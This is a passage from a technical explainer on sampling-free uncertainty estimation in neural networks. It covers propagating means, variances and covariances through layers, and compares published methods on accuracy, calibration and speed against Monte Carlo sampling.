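$$\mathrm{Var}[wx]=\underbrace{(\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2)}_{\mathbb E[w^2]}\underbrace{(\sigma_x^2+\mu_x^2)}_{\mathbb E[x^2]}-\mu_w^2\mu_x^2=(\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mu_x^2 .$$

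A unit adds up such products and a bias $b$. If they are all independent, their variances add:

$$\mu_a=\sum_j\mu_{w_j}\mu_{x_j}+\mu_b,\qquad \sigma_a^2=\sum_j\Big[(\sigma_{w_j}^2+\mu_{w_j}^2)\,\sigma_{x_j}^2+\sigma_{w_j}^2\,\mu_{x_j}^2\Big]+\sigma_b^2 .$$

Suppose a unit has one weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, one input with mean 2 and variance 0.25, and no bias. The pre-activation has mean 0.5 × 2 = 1 and variance (0.04 + 0.25) × 0.25 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.2325. The uncertain weight alone would give a variance of 0.16, and the uncertain input alone would give 0.0625. The remaining 0.01 comes from both varying at once.

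An ordinary layer needs one matrix multiplication, but Schmitt and Roth (2021) point out in *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* that this rule needs three, one for the means and two for the variances.

### ReLU: exact moments and the tangent

Let the pre-activation have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and write it as $\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU lets it through only when $z$ is greater than $-\mu/\sigma$. Integrating $\mu+\sigma z$ and its square over that range gives

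$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}]=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of $z$ and $\Phi$ is the probability that $z$ falls below a given value. The variance is the second expression minus the square of the first. These moments are exact if the pre-activation really is Gaussian.

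The delta method is simpler. It replaces a nonlinear function $g$ with its tangent at the mean, so the output has mean $g(\mu)$ and variance $g'(\mu)^2\sigma^2$. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when $\mu$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the output variance is either $\sigma^2$ or zero.

For the unit above, with mean 1 and variance 0.2325, the exact activation has mean 1.003 and variance 0.225, while the tangent gives 1 and 0.2325. The agreement is much worse when the mean lies closer to zero relative to the spread. The table shows pre-activations with a variance of 1:

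| Pre-activation mean | Exact mean | Exact variance | Tangent mean | Tangent variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.998 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.008 | 0.960 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.751 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0 | 0 or 1, by convention |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

The tangent is good enough when the mean is at least two standard deviations above zero, where it overstates the variance by at most about 4%. For negative means, the error in a single unit is small, but it can add up. If a later unit sums 100 independent activations whose pre-activations have mean −1 and variance 1, the sum has mean 8.3 and variance 6.8, but the tangent gives zero for both.

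For a smooth function, the tangent works if the function is nearly straight over the range where the pre-activation is likely to fall. The sigmoid curves too much over the likely range of the earlier logit, which has mean 3 and variance 9. The tangent gives a mean of 0.95 instead of 0.81 and a variance of 0.018 instead of 0.078.

The error in the mean matters as much as the error in the variance. Shekhovtsov and colleagues illustrate the error in the mean with a sigmoid unit that acts as a logical AND, giving 0.95 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.05 otherwise. If each input is 1 with probability one half, independently of the other, the unit's average output is 0.26. Feeding it the average inputs gives 0.05, as though one input were certainly 0. The delta method has the same error, because its output mean doesn't depend on the input variance.

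Wieczorek and colleagues measured the effect in large networks by replacing the moment formulas for activation functions in their own method with the tangent. Averaged over six benchmarks, the ECE rose from 2.2% to 3.5%, and the share of inputs the networks could answer at 0.5% risk fell from 19.1% to 17.4%. The formulas are therefore worth using where they exist, as they do for ReLU and for GELU, a smoother function common in transformers. There are also close approximations for the sigmoid.

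### Dropout, convolution, pooling and softmax

Dropout with rate $p$ multiplies an activation by zero with probability $p$ and by $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. This random factor has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$, so the rule for products leaves the mean unchanged and gives a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2+p\,\mu^2}{1-p}.$$

With a dropout rate of 0.1, the activation with mean 1.003 and variance 0.225 has a variance of 0.36 after dropout. Dropout also gives variance to activations that had none, which is how the method introduces uncertainty into an ordinary dropout network.

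A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the linear rule applies unchanged. If the weights are fixed, existing fast code can run the ordinary convolution on the means and a second one, with squared weights and no bias, on the variances.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in a small window, needs a new formula. For two independent Gaussians with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$, the larger one has mean

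$$\mu_1\Phi(d)+\mu_2\Phi(-d)+\theta\varphi(d),\qquad \theta=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2},\quad d=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\theta}.$$

The variance of the maximum has a similar formula. For two activations with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56, although both activations have a mean of 0. There is no such formula for a window of four, so one takes the maximum of each pair, treats it as Gaussian and combines the two results in the same way. For four activations with mean 0 and variance 1, this gives a mean of 1.030, compared with the true value of 1.029. Schmitt and Roth use a cruder rule that keeps the mean and variance of the activation with the largest mean.

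At the output, the easiest way to average the softmax is to sample the logits from their Gaussians, as with the linearized Laplace approximation. Sampling takes hardly any time and also gives the separate predictions needed to compute mutual information.

A formula can replace even this step. For class $k$ out of $K$, with logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$,

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{softmax}_k]\approx\frac{1}{2-K+\sum_{j\neq k}1/\mathbb E[\sigma(z_k-z_j)]},$$

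where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Each difference between two logits is Gaussian, so MacKay's formula can supply the averages on the right. If three logits have means of 3, 0 and 0 and no variance, the first class gets a probability of 0.91, exactly as with the ordinary softmax. Giving each logit a variance of 1 lowers this to 0.83.

### Which uncertainty the variance represents

The same rules can carry noise in the inputs, noise from dropout or uncertainty about the weights. In the running example, with a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2, each source by itself gives a different variance:

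| What varies | Variance of the pre-activation | What one has to supply | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, with variance 0.25 | 0.0625 | the noise level of the sensor | aleatoric |
| Dropout on the input, at rate 0.1 | 0.111 | the dropout rate | epistemic, if dropout stands for an approximate posterior |
| The weight, with variance 0.04 | 0.16 | a variance for every weight | epistemic |

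When a network tracks several sources of uncertainty at once, it adds them into one variance per activation, so the output variance alone does not show how much each source contributed. A second pass with one source switched off can show how much that source contributed.

Frey and Hinton derived the ReLU moments in 1999 for belief networks, models whose hidden units are themselves random. In 2013 Wang and Manning used similar rules in fast dropout, which replaces the random switching of units during training with its mean and variance. They aimed to improve training and did not estimate the uncertainty of predictions. Hernández-Lobato and Adams added uncertain weights in 2015 with probabilistic backpropagation, a training method for fully connected regression networks.

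Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, carried input noise through convolutional networks for vision. They did not give each weight a variance, because that would have greatly increased the number of parameters. Their method adds only one parameter, the variance of the input noise. They derived the method from assumed density filtering, which replaces the true distribution after each layer with the closest one from a simple family. Among independent Gaussians, the closest is the one with the same means and variances as the true distribution.

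Next, *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) treated dropout noise like measurement error in physics and passed its variance forward to the output, but computed the means as in an ordinary network. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2020) also corrected the means, but only for fully connected networks. *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2023) added convolution, max pooling and softmax.

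### Training a network with the same moments

Propagated moments can also help to find the weight distribution in the first place. Bayes by Backprop draws random weights to estimate the first term of the evidence lower bound, the average log-probability of the data. But the weights affect this term only through the network's output. If the output has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and observations scatter around it with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, the average is

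$$\mathbb E[\ln p(y\mid\theta)]=-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi s^2)-\frac{(y-\mu)^2+v}{2s^2}.$$

The last term is 1.2325/2 = 0.62 for an output with mean 1 and variance 0.2325, an observation of 2 and a noise variance of 1. Both $\mu$ and $v$ depend smoothly on the mean and variance of every weight, so ordinary backpropagation can adjust all the weight means and variances without random sampling. The formula favors a small $v$, but the bound's second term, which penalizes moving away from the prior, keeps the weight variances from shrinking to zero.

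Wu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 as deterministic variational inference. Their full version also tracks covariances. Schmitt and Roth compared it with variational inference by sampling on seven of the UCI regression datasets, a standard collection of small tables. The deterministic method had the better average log-likelihood on three datasets and sampling on the other four. Each was sometimes much better than the other. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the deterministic method scored −1.01 and sampling −2.38, where higher is better. Dropping the covariances lowered the deterministic score only to −1.06, but these networks had a single hidden layer, so the neglected covariances had little chance to build up.

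In a classifier, the average log-probability has no exact formula, so Schmitt and Roth sample the logits. They also reduce the number of parameters by tying each weight's variance to its mean:

$$\sigma_{w_{ij}}^2=\alpha_j\,\mu_{w_{ij}}^2 .$$

All the weights that multiply input $j$ share one factor $\alpha_j$. With $\alpha_j=0.16$, a weight with mean 0.5 has variance 0.04, as in the running example. The layer then needs one new parameter per input instead of one per weight, and two matrix multiplications instead of three.

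A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-100 had an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 27.4% for an ordinary network and 27.9% for Monte Carlo dropout with eight samples. Its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.133 for the ordinary network and 0.116 for dropout, but on CIFAR-10 dropout had the lower ECE. On ImageNet, the method had practically the same error rate as the ordinary network and a higher ECE (0.039 compared with 0.031).

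Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) had much more trouble training by propagated moments than Schmitt and Roth did. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, their ResNet-18 reached 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same architecture trained with sampled weights reached 91.5%. They found the method very sensitive to its settings. Schmitt and Roth reached about 94% on the same dataset with the same type of network, both with tied variances and with a separate variance for each weight, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be inherent in propagating moments. The two teams handled several details of training differently, and neither tested which of them mattered.

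Tractable approximate Gaussian inference (TAGI), which Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri published in 2021, does without gradient descent. It treats a weight and the predicted observation as jointly Gaussian and uses the standard formula for updating one Gaussian quantity after observing another:

$$\mu_w^{\text{new}}=\mu_w+\frac{C}{\sigma_y^2}\,(y-\mu_y),\qquad \big(\sigma_w^{2}\big)^{\text{new}}=\sigma_w^2-\frac{C^2}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

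Here $C$ is the covariance between the weight and the observation, and $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the predicted observation, including the noise.

For the weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, an exact input of 2 and a noise variance of 0.04, the predicted observation has mean 2 × 0.5 = 1 and variance 4 × 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.2. Its covariance with the weight is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, and dividing this by the observation's variance gives a gain of 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. If the observation is 1.5, the weight's mean moves to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.7 and its variance falls to 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.008.

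This is the exact posterior for a single linear unit. In a deep network, TAGI applies the formula backward from layer to layer, first updating the output, then the activations and weights that produced it. It needs no learning rate and can learn from one example at a time. But it approximates the nonlinear functions by their tangents and assumes the weights are independent, and each update builds on the approximations in the previous one. Probabilistic backpropagation makes similar updates but computes them from the derivatives of the observation's log-probability. In this example it gives the same new mean and variance.

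### Accuracy and speed compared with sampling

When the weights or the dropout noise are given, the natural check is whether one pass reproduces the result of many random runs. On small regression problems it usually does. Brach and colleagues compared their single-shot dropout with 10,000 runs of Monte Carlo dropout on nine UCI datasets. The table shows four of them, with the NLL on test data (lower is better) and the running time in seconds:

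| Dataset | NLL, sampling | NLL, one pass | Time, sampling | Time, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.51 | 0.04 |
| Protein structure | 2.90 | 2.91 | 31.38 | 0.05 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 2.35 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| Naval propulsion | −4.36 | −3.60 | 9.69 | 0.04 |

Only the naval dataset shows a clear loss. Brach and colleagues consider it a special case because its outcome is a fixed function of the inputs and almost no uncertainty remains. Postels and colleagues had found a similar loss on the same dataset.

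The speedups in the table range from about 50 to 630. Brach and colleagues write that the speedup corresponds roughly to the number of runs, but that would be a factor of 10,000 here. The computer presumably handled many of these small runs in parallel. Few people would use 10,000 samples in practice, so the number of samples needed to match one pass is more informative than the speedup.

On the Boston data, Postels and colleagues found that one pass took about as long as drawing 175 samples. The standard deviation from the single pass was closer to the 10,000-sample reference than the standard deviation from 500 samples. Its mean, which they had not corrected for the noise, was less accurate than the mean of just over 100 samples.

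On images, fewer dropout samples were enough to match the single pass. Brach and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with dropout on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 71.7% with ordinary prediction, 74.7% with 50 dropout samples and 74.6% with the single pass. They then trained the network on only five of the ten classes and used the entropy of its predictions to detect images from the other five. The single pass detected them about as well as Monte Carlo dropout with 20 samples, and slightly less well than Monte Carlo dropout with around 30. The entropies from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98 on the classes used in training and 0.97 on the others.

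The approximation can also fail badly. Postels and colleagues applied theirs to Bayesian SegNet, which assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene and has dropout in its middle layers. The propagated variances were far too small, differing from the variances computed from 50 samples by 93.7% of the sampled variance on average. They attribute this to the many layers between the last dropout and the output, over which the neglected covariances matter more and more. Even so, both methods highlighted similar regions, mostly the edges of objects, and error rates were similar along the two rankings of pixels by uncertainty. The propagated variance in that network could therefore help decide which pixels to distrust, but it was not a reliable estimate of the size of the uncertainty.

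How long a pass takes depends heavily on the software. For Schmitt and Roth's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, one pass took 34 milliseconds per batch of 100 images. That was nearly six times as long as the ordinary network (5.8 milliseconds) and only a little faster than eight dropout samples (47 milliseconds). Wieczorek and colleagues used optimized and compiled code, and their pass took two to three times as long as a single sample across several architectures.

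### Small processors

Embedded devices, such as the computers in sensors and appliances, can benefit most from a single pass because they often must process one input at a time with little computing power. Klein and colleagues implemented the method for ARM processors like those in small single-board computers. Because standard libraries have no layers that operate on means and variances, the researchers wrote their own for TVM, a compiler that generates machine code for neural networks and searches for the fastest version of that code on a given processor.

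Computing the mean and variance together saved time because they share intermediate results. Passing on $\mathbb E[x^2]$ instead of the variance also saved time, because the ReLU formulas already produce it and the next layer can use it directly. In the running example, $\mathbb E[w^2]$ is 0.29 and $\mathbb E[x^2]$ is 4.25, so the variance is 0.29 × 4.25 − 1 = 0.2325, as before. Although ReLU and max pooling are simple layers, they accounted for more than half of LeNet's running time after tuning.

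The headline result is a speedup of up to 3,936 times over prediction with 30 samples. (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which describes the same system, gives a maximum of 4,200.) But much of that comes from better software. The sampling ran in Pyro, a general-purpose Python library, while the single pass ran as tuned machine code. Klein and colleagues also timed ordinary networks as tuned code, which allows a fairer estimate. The times below are for one image on a Cortex-A72 processor:

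| Network | 30 samples in Pyro | One pass with variances | Ordinary network, tuned | 30 tuned ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 598 ms | 0.15 ms | 0.094 ms | 2.8 ms |
| LeNet | 744 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.24 ms | 7.3 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 29 s | 0.76 s | 0.035 s | 1.05 s |

The last column multiplies the one before it by 30 and leaves out the time for drawing random weights, so it somewhat understates how long sampling takes. By this estimate, the single pass is about 19 times as fast as 30 samples for the smallest network, 5 times for LeNet and 1.4 times for ResNet-18. This advantage is far smaller than the headline claim, and for ResNet-18 it would disappear if 20 samples were enough.

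Direct training had worked poorly, so Klein and colleagues trained the networks with sampled weights and then transferred the means and variances. The transferred variances gave poor uncertainty estimates, so they multiplied every variance by the same factor, between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the network and dataset, and then trained briefly with propagated moments. In the results below, AUROC measures how well mutual information detects unfamiliar images. These were photographs of clothing for the networks trained on digits, and photographs of house numbers for those trained on the other two datasets.

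| Network and training data | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, one pass | AUROC, sampling | AUROC, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 91.2% | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 81.5% | 63.9% | 0.862 | 0.783 |

The better detection on CIFAR-10 is not strong evidence for the single pass, since the researchers chose the scaling factor based on its detection performance and did not adjust the sampled network in the same way. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10 but includes more varied pictures from ImageNet. The single pass lost almost 18 percentage points of accuracy on CINIC-10. Klein and colleagues suspect this happened because the true distributions of the activations were too far from Gaussian.

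Making only the last layer uncertain reduced the running time of the ResNet-18 from 1,025 to 36 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, this version kept an accuracy of 92.0% and an AUROC of 0.956. On CINIC-10, its accuracy was only 37.7%, while the same last-layer network reached 82.4% with sampling. A build-up of errors over many layers can't explain the lower accuracy, because the variance passes through just one layer.

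## Errors from correlation, depth and non-Gaussian shapes

Variance propagation assumes that the activations in a layer are independent and that every pre-activation is Gaussian. Neither assumption is quite true, and errors in one layer carry into the next. Tracking covariances removes the need to assume independence, but it takes much more computation. Non-Gaussian shapes are harder to handle, and the exact method described below works for only one uncertain layer.

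### Activations that vary together

Suppose a hidden layer holds $m$ copies of one Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is their average. The average equals the original variable, so its variance is 1. Variance propagation treats the copies as independent and gives $1/m$, which is 100 times too small for 100 copies. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) uses this example to show that the propagated variance can be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor. Variance propagation can also overstate the variance. The difference between two copies is always 0, so its variance is 0, but variance propagation gives 2.

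Units in a real network share sources of randomness, though they aren't copies of each other. If the inputs are exact and the weights are independent, the units of the first hidden layer are independent because each has its own weights. Correlations begin in the second layer, where every unit receives the same uncertain activations, or in the first layer if the sensors are noisy. These correlations usually show up as a gap between the propagated and sampled variance that grows with depth, as in the street-scene network that Postels and colleagues tested.

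### Carrying the full covariance matrix

Covariance propagation replaces the list of variances with a matrix $\Sigma$, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. If the weights $W$ are fixed, a layer's weighted sums have mean and covariance

$$\mu_a=W\mu_x+b,\qquad \Sigma_a=W\,\Sigma_x W^\top .$$

In the two-sensor example, unit A has weights 1 and 1, unit B has weights 1 and −1, and the sensors have variances 4 and 1. The product has 5 on the diagonal and 3 off the diagonal, as before. Independent uncertain weights add only to the diagonal.

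The difficult step is the activation function. Wright and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the pre-activations are Gaussian with covariance $c_{ij}$, the activations $z_i$ and $z_j$ have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{c_{ij}^{\,k}}{k!}\;\frac{\partial^k\,\mathbb E[z_i]}{\partial\mu_i^k}\;\frac{\partial^k\,\mathbb E[z_j]}{\partial\mu_j^k}.$$

For ReLU, the first derivative is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the probability that the unit is on. Unit A is on half the time and unit B 67% of the time, so the first term is 3 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.01. The second term adds 0.13, and the remaining terms add less than 0.01 in total. The covariance after ReLU is therefore 1.14. A later unit that adds the two activations has a variance of 1.70 + 2.65 + 2 × 1.14, or about 6.6, while variance propagation gives about 4.4.

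A few terms are usually enough. Wright and colleagues checked pairs of pre-activations with variance 1, correlation 0.5 and means from −5 to 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for the approximation in deterministic variational inference (DVI), the earlier method for training with propagated moments.

The series converges slowly when the correlation is close to 1, and a unit's correlation with itself is exactly 1. For a pre-activation with mean 0 and variance 1, one term gives a ReLU variance of 0.25 and two terms give 0.33, but the exact value is 0.34. The exact formula is therefore better for variances, and the series is best used only for covariances between different units.

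Wright and colleagues also compared the propagated output variance with the variance of 75,000 random samples in networks with fixed weights and noisy inputs. In fully connected random networks, the sampled variance averaged 1.010 times the propagated variance with four layers and 1.016 times with eight. In a trained digit classifier, the average ratio was between 1.001 and 1.009 for all ten logits. For PL-DNN, an older method that uses piecewise-linear approximations, these ratios ranged from 1.38 to 1.73.

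Tracking the full covariance takes far more computation, however. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, an ordinary pass needs a million multiplications, while the product $W\Sigma W^\top$ needs two billion. The problem is worse for images, where a convolutional layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 activations and about two billion distinct covariances.

### Exact formulas and skip connections

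Kuang and Lin replace the series with exact formulas for several activation functions, including ReLU, GELU, sine and the step function, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. For two step units, the covariance is the probability that both output 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities of doing so. If their pre-activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and correlation 0.6, both output 1 about 35% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent, so the covariance is about 0.10. The probability that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given limits has no elementary formula in general. Kuang and Lin reduce it to a one-dimensional integral, which they approximate by evaluating the integrand at ten points.

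Their formulas also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input, or a weighted sum of it, to the layer's output. Many deep networks use these skip connections. The two parts depend on the same input, so they are correlated, and their covariance follows from a standard identity for Gaussians:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(a),x\big)=\mathrm{Cov}(a,x)\;\mathbb E[g'(a)].$$

If a layer computes $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU part has variance 0.34. Its average slope is 0.5, so its covariance with $x$ is 0.5. The total variance is 1 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.34. Treating the two parts as independent gives 1.34.

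To test the method on whole networks, Kuang and Lin built 36 random networks with either five hidden layers of 400 units or twenty of 100. They trained some briefly on ten random examples. For each network, they found the true mean and variance of the output by sampling, then measured the KL divergence between the Gaussian with those moments and the Gaussian each method produced. The inputs had a variance of 0.01, 1 or 100.

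One of the other methods was linearization, which applies the delta method to the whole network. Two others were versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few chosen inputs around the mean and takes a weighted mean and variance of the outputs. At the largest input variance, the median ratios of their KL divergence to that of exact moment matching were:

| Method | Median ratio |
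|---|---|
| Unscented transform, 1995 version | about 33 |
| Linearization | about 340 |
| Unscented transform, 2002 version | about 2,000 |

The figure for linearization excludes four networks where it gave no finite result. These ratios are so large partly because a variance of 100 is far outside the range where a tangent is accurate. The 2002 transform also places its points very close to the mean by default, so it misses most of a wide distribution. But even at a variance of 0.01, exact moment matching was more accurate than linearization in all 32 networks with finite results.

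The comparison with sampling is less one-sided. For the wide residual networks, one pass took 88 milliseconds, and 65,536 samples took 1.79 seconds. At that rate, about 3,200 samples take as long as one pass, enough to estimate the variance to within roughly 2.5% if the output is close to Gaussian. Kuang and Lin write that the cost of Monte Carlo sampling grows exponentially with the input dimension, but for plain sampling the standard error depends only on the variance of the output and the number of samples. Their formulas don't cover softmax, so the method can't yet handle the attention layers in transformers.

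### How errors build up with depth

Even with exact formulas for each layer, moment matching is approximate for a deep network because it replaces each layer's true distribution with a Gaussian before going on to the next. Kuang and Lin prove that when the input's standard deviation $s$ is small, the resulting error is at most proportional to $s^4$. Linearization generally has an error proportional to $s^2$, because it misses the shift in the mean that a curved function causes, which is proportional to the variance.

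The theorem measures error by the averages of smooth test functions. It applies to smooth activation functions such as GELU and sine, but not to ReLU or the step function. It also covers only small variances, so it doesn't explain the results at a variance of 100.

The error after a layer is at most a constant times the error before it, plus the error the layer introduces. The constant depends on the size of the weights and the derivatives of the activation function. If it were 2 in every layer, an early error could grow about a millionfold in twenty layers. Real networks can behave much better than this worst case, as the ratio of 1.016 after eight layers shows.

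Bayesian networks seem harder. Thompson and colleagues note that DVI's predictive distribution is already badly distorted after five layers and that the method has been competitive only with one or two layers. One reason may be that every layer of a Bayesian network multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, and a product of Gaussians is not Gaussian. For example, the product of two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 also has mean 0 and variance 1, but it lies more than three standard deviations from zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian.

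### Correct moments, wrong shape

Kuang and Lin give a small network on which their method fails. The input is Gaussian with mean 0. The hidden unit outputs 2 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has mean 1 and variance 1. The output unit gives $\alpha$ if the hidden unit exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Since the hidden unit never exceeds 2, the output is always 0.

Moment matching replaces the hidden unit with a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with a probability of 2.3%. For $\alpha=1{,}000$, it therefore gives the output a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 149. Tracking covariances can't correct this error, because each layer has only one unit. The Gaussian has the right mean and variance for the hidden layer, but its wrong shape makes the output's mean and variance wrong.

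The small examples make convenient tests for code, since the true variances are known:

| Test | True variance | Assuming independence | Exact moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 copies | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| One copy minus another | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.34 | 1.34 | 2.34 |
| Step units, with $\alpha=1$ | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

No fast method can compute the mean output of every network exactly unless P = NP. Step units can turn $n$ Gaussian inputs into $n$ random bits, and later layers can check whether those bits satisfy a logical formula. The mean output is then the fraction of bit patterns that satisfy the formula. Computing it exactly would give the number of solutions, and counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. This is a worst-case result, so a fast method could still be accurate on the networks people use.

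### Propagating the whole distribution

Thompson and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption for a single Bayesian layer. They describe each random quantity $X$ by its characteristic function,

$$\phi_X(t)=\mathbb E\big[e^{itX}\big],$$

which determines the entire distribution, including the tails. For independent quantities, the characteristic function of a sum is the product of the separate characteristic functions. This makes weighted sums easy, and the calculation runs as follows:

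1. For each unit, multiply the characteristic functions of the bias and of each weight times its input. The result belongs to the pre-activation $a$.
2. Apply ReLU, which moves all the probability below zero to exactly zero:
$$\phi_{\mathrm{ReLU}(a)}(t)=P(a\le 0)+\int_0^\infty e^{ita}\,p(a)\,da .$$
If $a$ is Gaussian, the integral has a closed form.
3. Scale the result for each unit by its fixed output weight, and multiply over all the units to get the characteristic function of the output.
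4. If the full density is needed, recover it with an inverse Fourier transform.

For a unit that is rarely on, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance can greatly underestimate the probability of large activations. If the pre-activation has mean −2 and variance 1, the activation after ReLU exceeds 0.5 with a probability of 0.6%. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the activation exceeds 0.5 with a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. When a layer sums many such units, the result is closer to Gaussian, but the tails converge last. With 128 units, the largest difference between the probabilities that DVI and sampling gave to the same event averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and reached 0.064 for the worst input.

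To test their training method, CF-VI, where data are missing, Thompson and colleagues trained a small network on 30 noisy points from a sine curve, with none between −1 and 1. They then applied CF-VI, DVI and the series of Wright and colleagues to the same trained weights, using 100,000 samples as the reference. All three methods agreed with the reference where there were training data. In the gap, where a user most needs accurate uncertainty, the two Gaussian methods gave 99% intervals that were too narrow, and only CF-VI matched the reference. The units of the network's single Bayesian layer are independent and have no covariances to estimate, so the error presumably came from assuming a Gaussian shape.

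### Insurance claims and image classes

The effect of non-Gaussian tails is most extreme in a model of French motor insurance claims. The network's output $\eta$ sets the expected claim at $e^\eta$ euros, so adding 2 to $\eta$ multiplies the claim by 7.4. A slightly heavier tail in $\eta$ therefore greatly increases the probability of a large claim. For a driver with a poor record, DVI understated the model's probability of a claim above €80,000 by a factor of 100 million. Sampling was off by a similar factor with 1,000 draws and needed 100 billion draws to reach the CF-VI value.

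That factor compares different calculations for the same model, so it doesn't show that the model's own probability is right. Claims held out from training are better evidence. Across all of them, CF-VI's NLL was lower than the other methods' by a median of 0.07 to 0.12 per claim. On the largest 0.1% of claims, which could ruin an insurer, it was lower by 41 to 90, so the Gaussian approximation matters far more for these claims than for typical ones.

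On images, the results are mixed. Thompson and colleagues took a trained image network, froze it and fitted different final layers to its features. Accuracy was nearly the same for all of them, at about 81.5% on CIFAR-100 and 96.1% on CIFAR-10. Their calibration differed:

| Final layers | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-VI | 3.14 | 0.790 | 2.45 | 0.173 |
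| Ordinary network | 5.56 | 0.782 | 2.50 | 0.169 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 4.84 | 0.809 | 1.90 | 0.160 |
| DVI | 7.94 | 0.847 | 1.45 | 0.159 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 29.29 | 1.109 | 1.32 | 0.149 |

CF-VI had the lowest ECE of the nine methods on CIFAR-100, but the ordinary network had a slightly better NLL. On CIFAR-10, CF-VI ranked sixth in ECE. Thompson and colleagues suggest that their method helps most when there are many classes, but two datasets are limited evidence for this. They also didn't include temperature scaling, which reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 with little computation in earlier work.

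The method's main limitation is that it requires independent units. It can't represent correlations between activations, so it can't continue through a second uncertain layer. For now, one can either track covariances through many layers by assuming Gaussian distributions, or track the exact shape of the distribution through a single layer.

### Why better propagation can give worse predictions

In the regression tests by Thompson and colleagues, predictions got worse as the covariances became more accurate. They ranked eight methods by NLL on eight of the UCI datasets. The three methods below used the same network, with two Bayesian hidden layers of 50 units. The last two columns give results for the dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, and lower values are better.

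| Method | Covariances between units | Average rank | NLL, energy | Prediction error, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal DVI | none | 2.75 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Full DVI | rough formula | 4.13 | 1.23 | 1.97 |
| Wright and colleagues | series | 5.63 | 1.57 | 2.10 |

The diagonal version tied with CF-VI and came close to the best method, a deep ensemble, which had an average rank of 2.63.

This is probably because each method also trained the network it was tested on. Kuang and Lin illustrate how training can compensate for a wrong formula. Suppose a unit multiplies a Gaussian number with variance 1 by a weight $a$. The true variance of the result is $a^2$, but suppose the code computes it as $2a$. If a variance of 9 fits the data best, training will settle on $a=4.5$, for which the faulty formula returns 9. The predictions are fine as long as they are made with that formula, but sampling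 from the same network would give a variance of 20.25.

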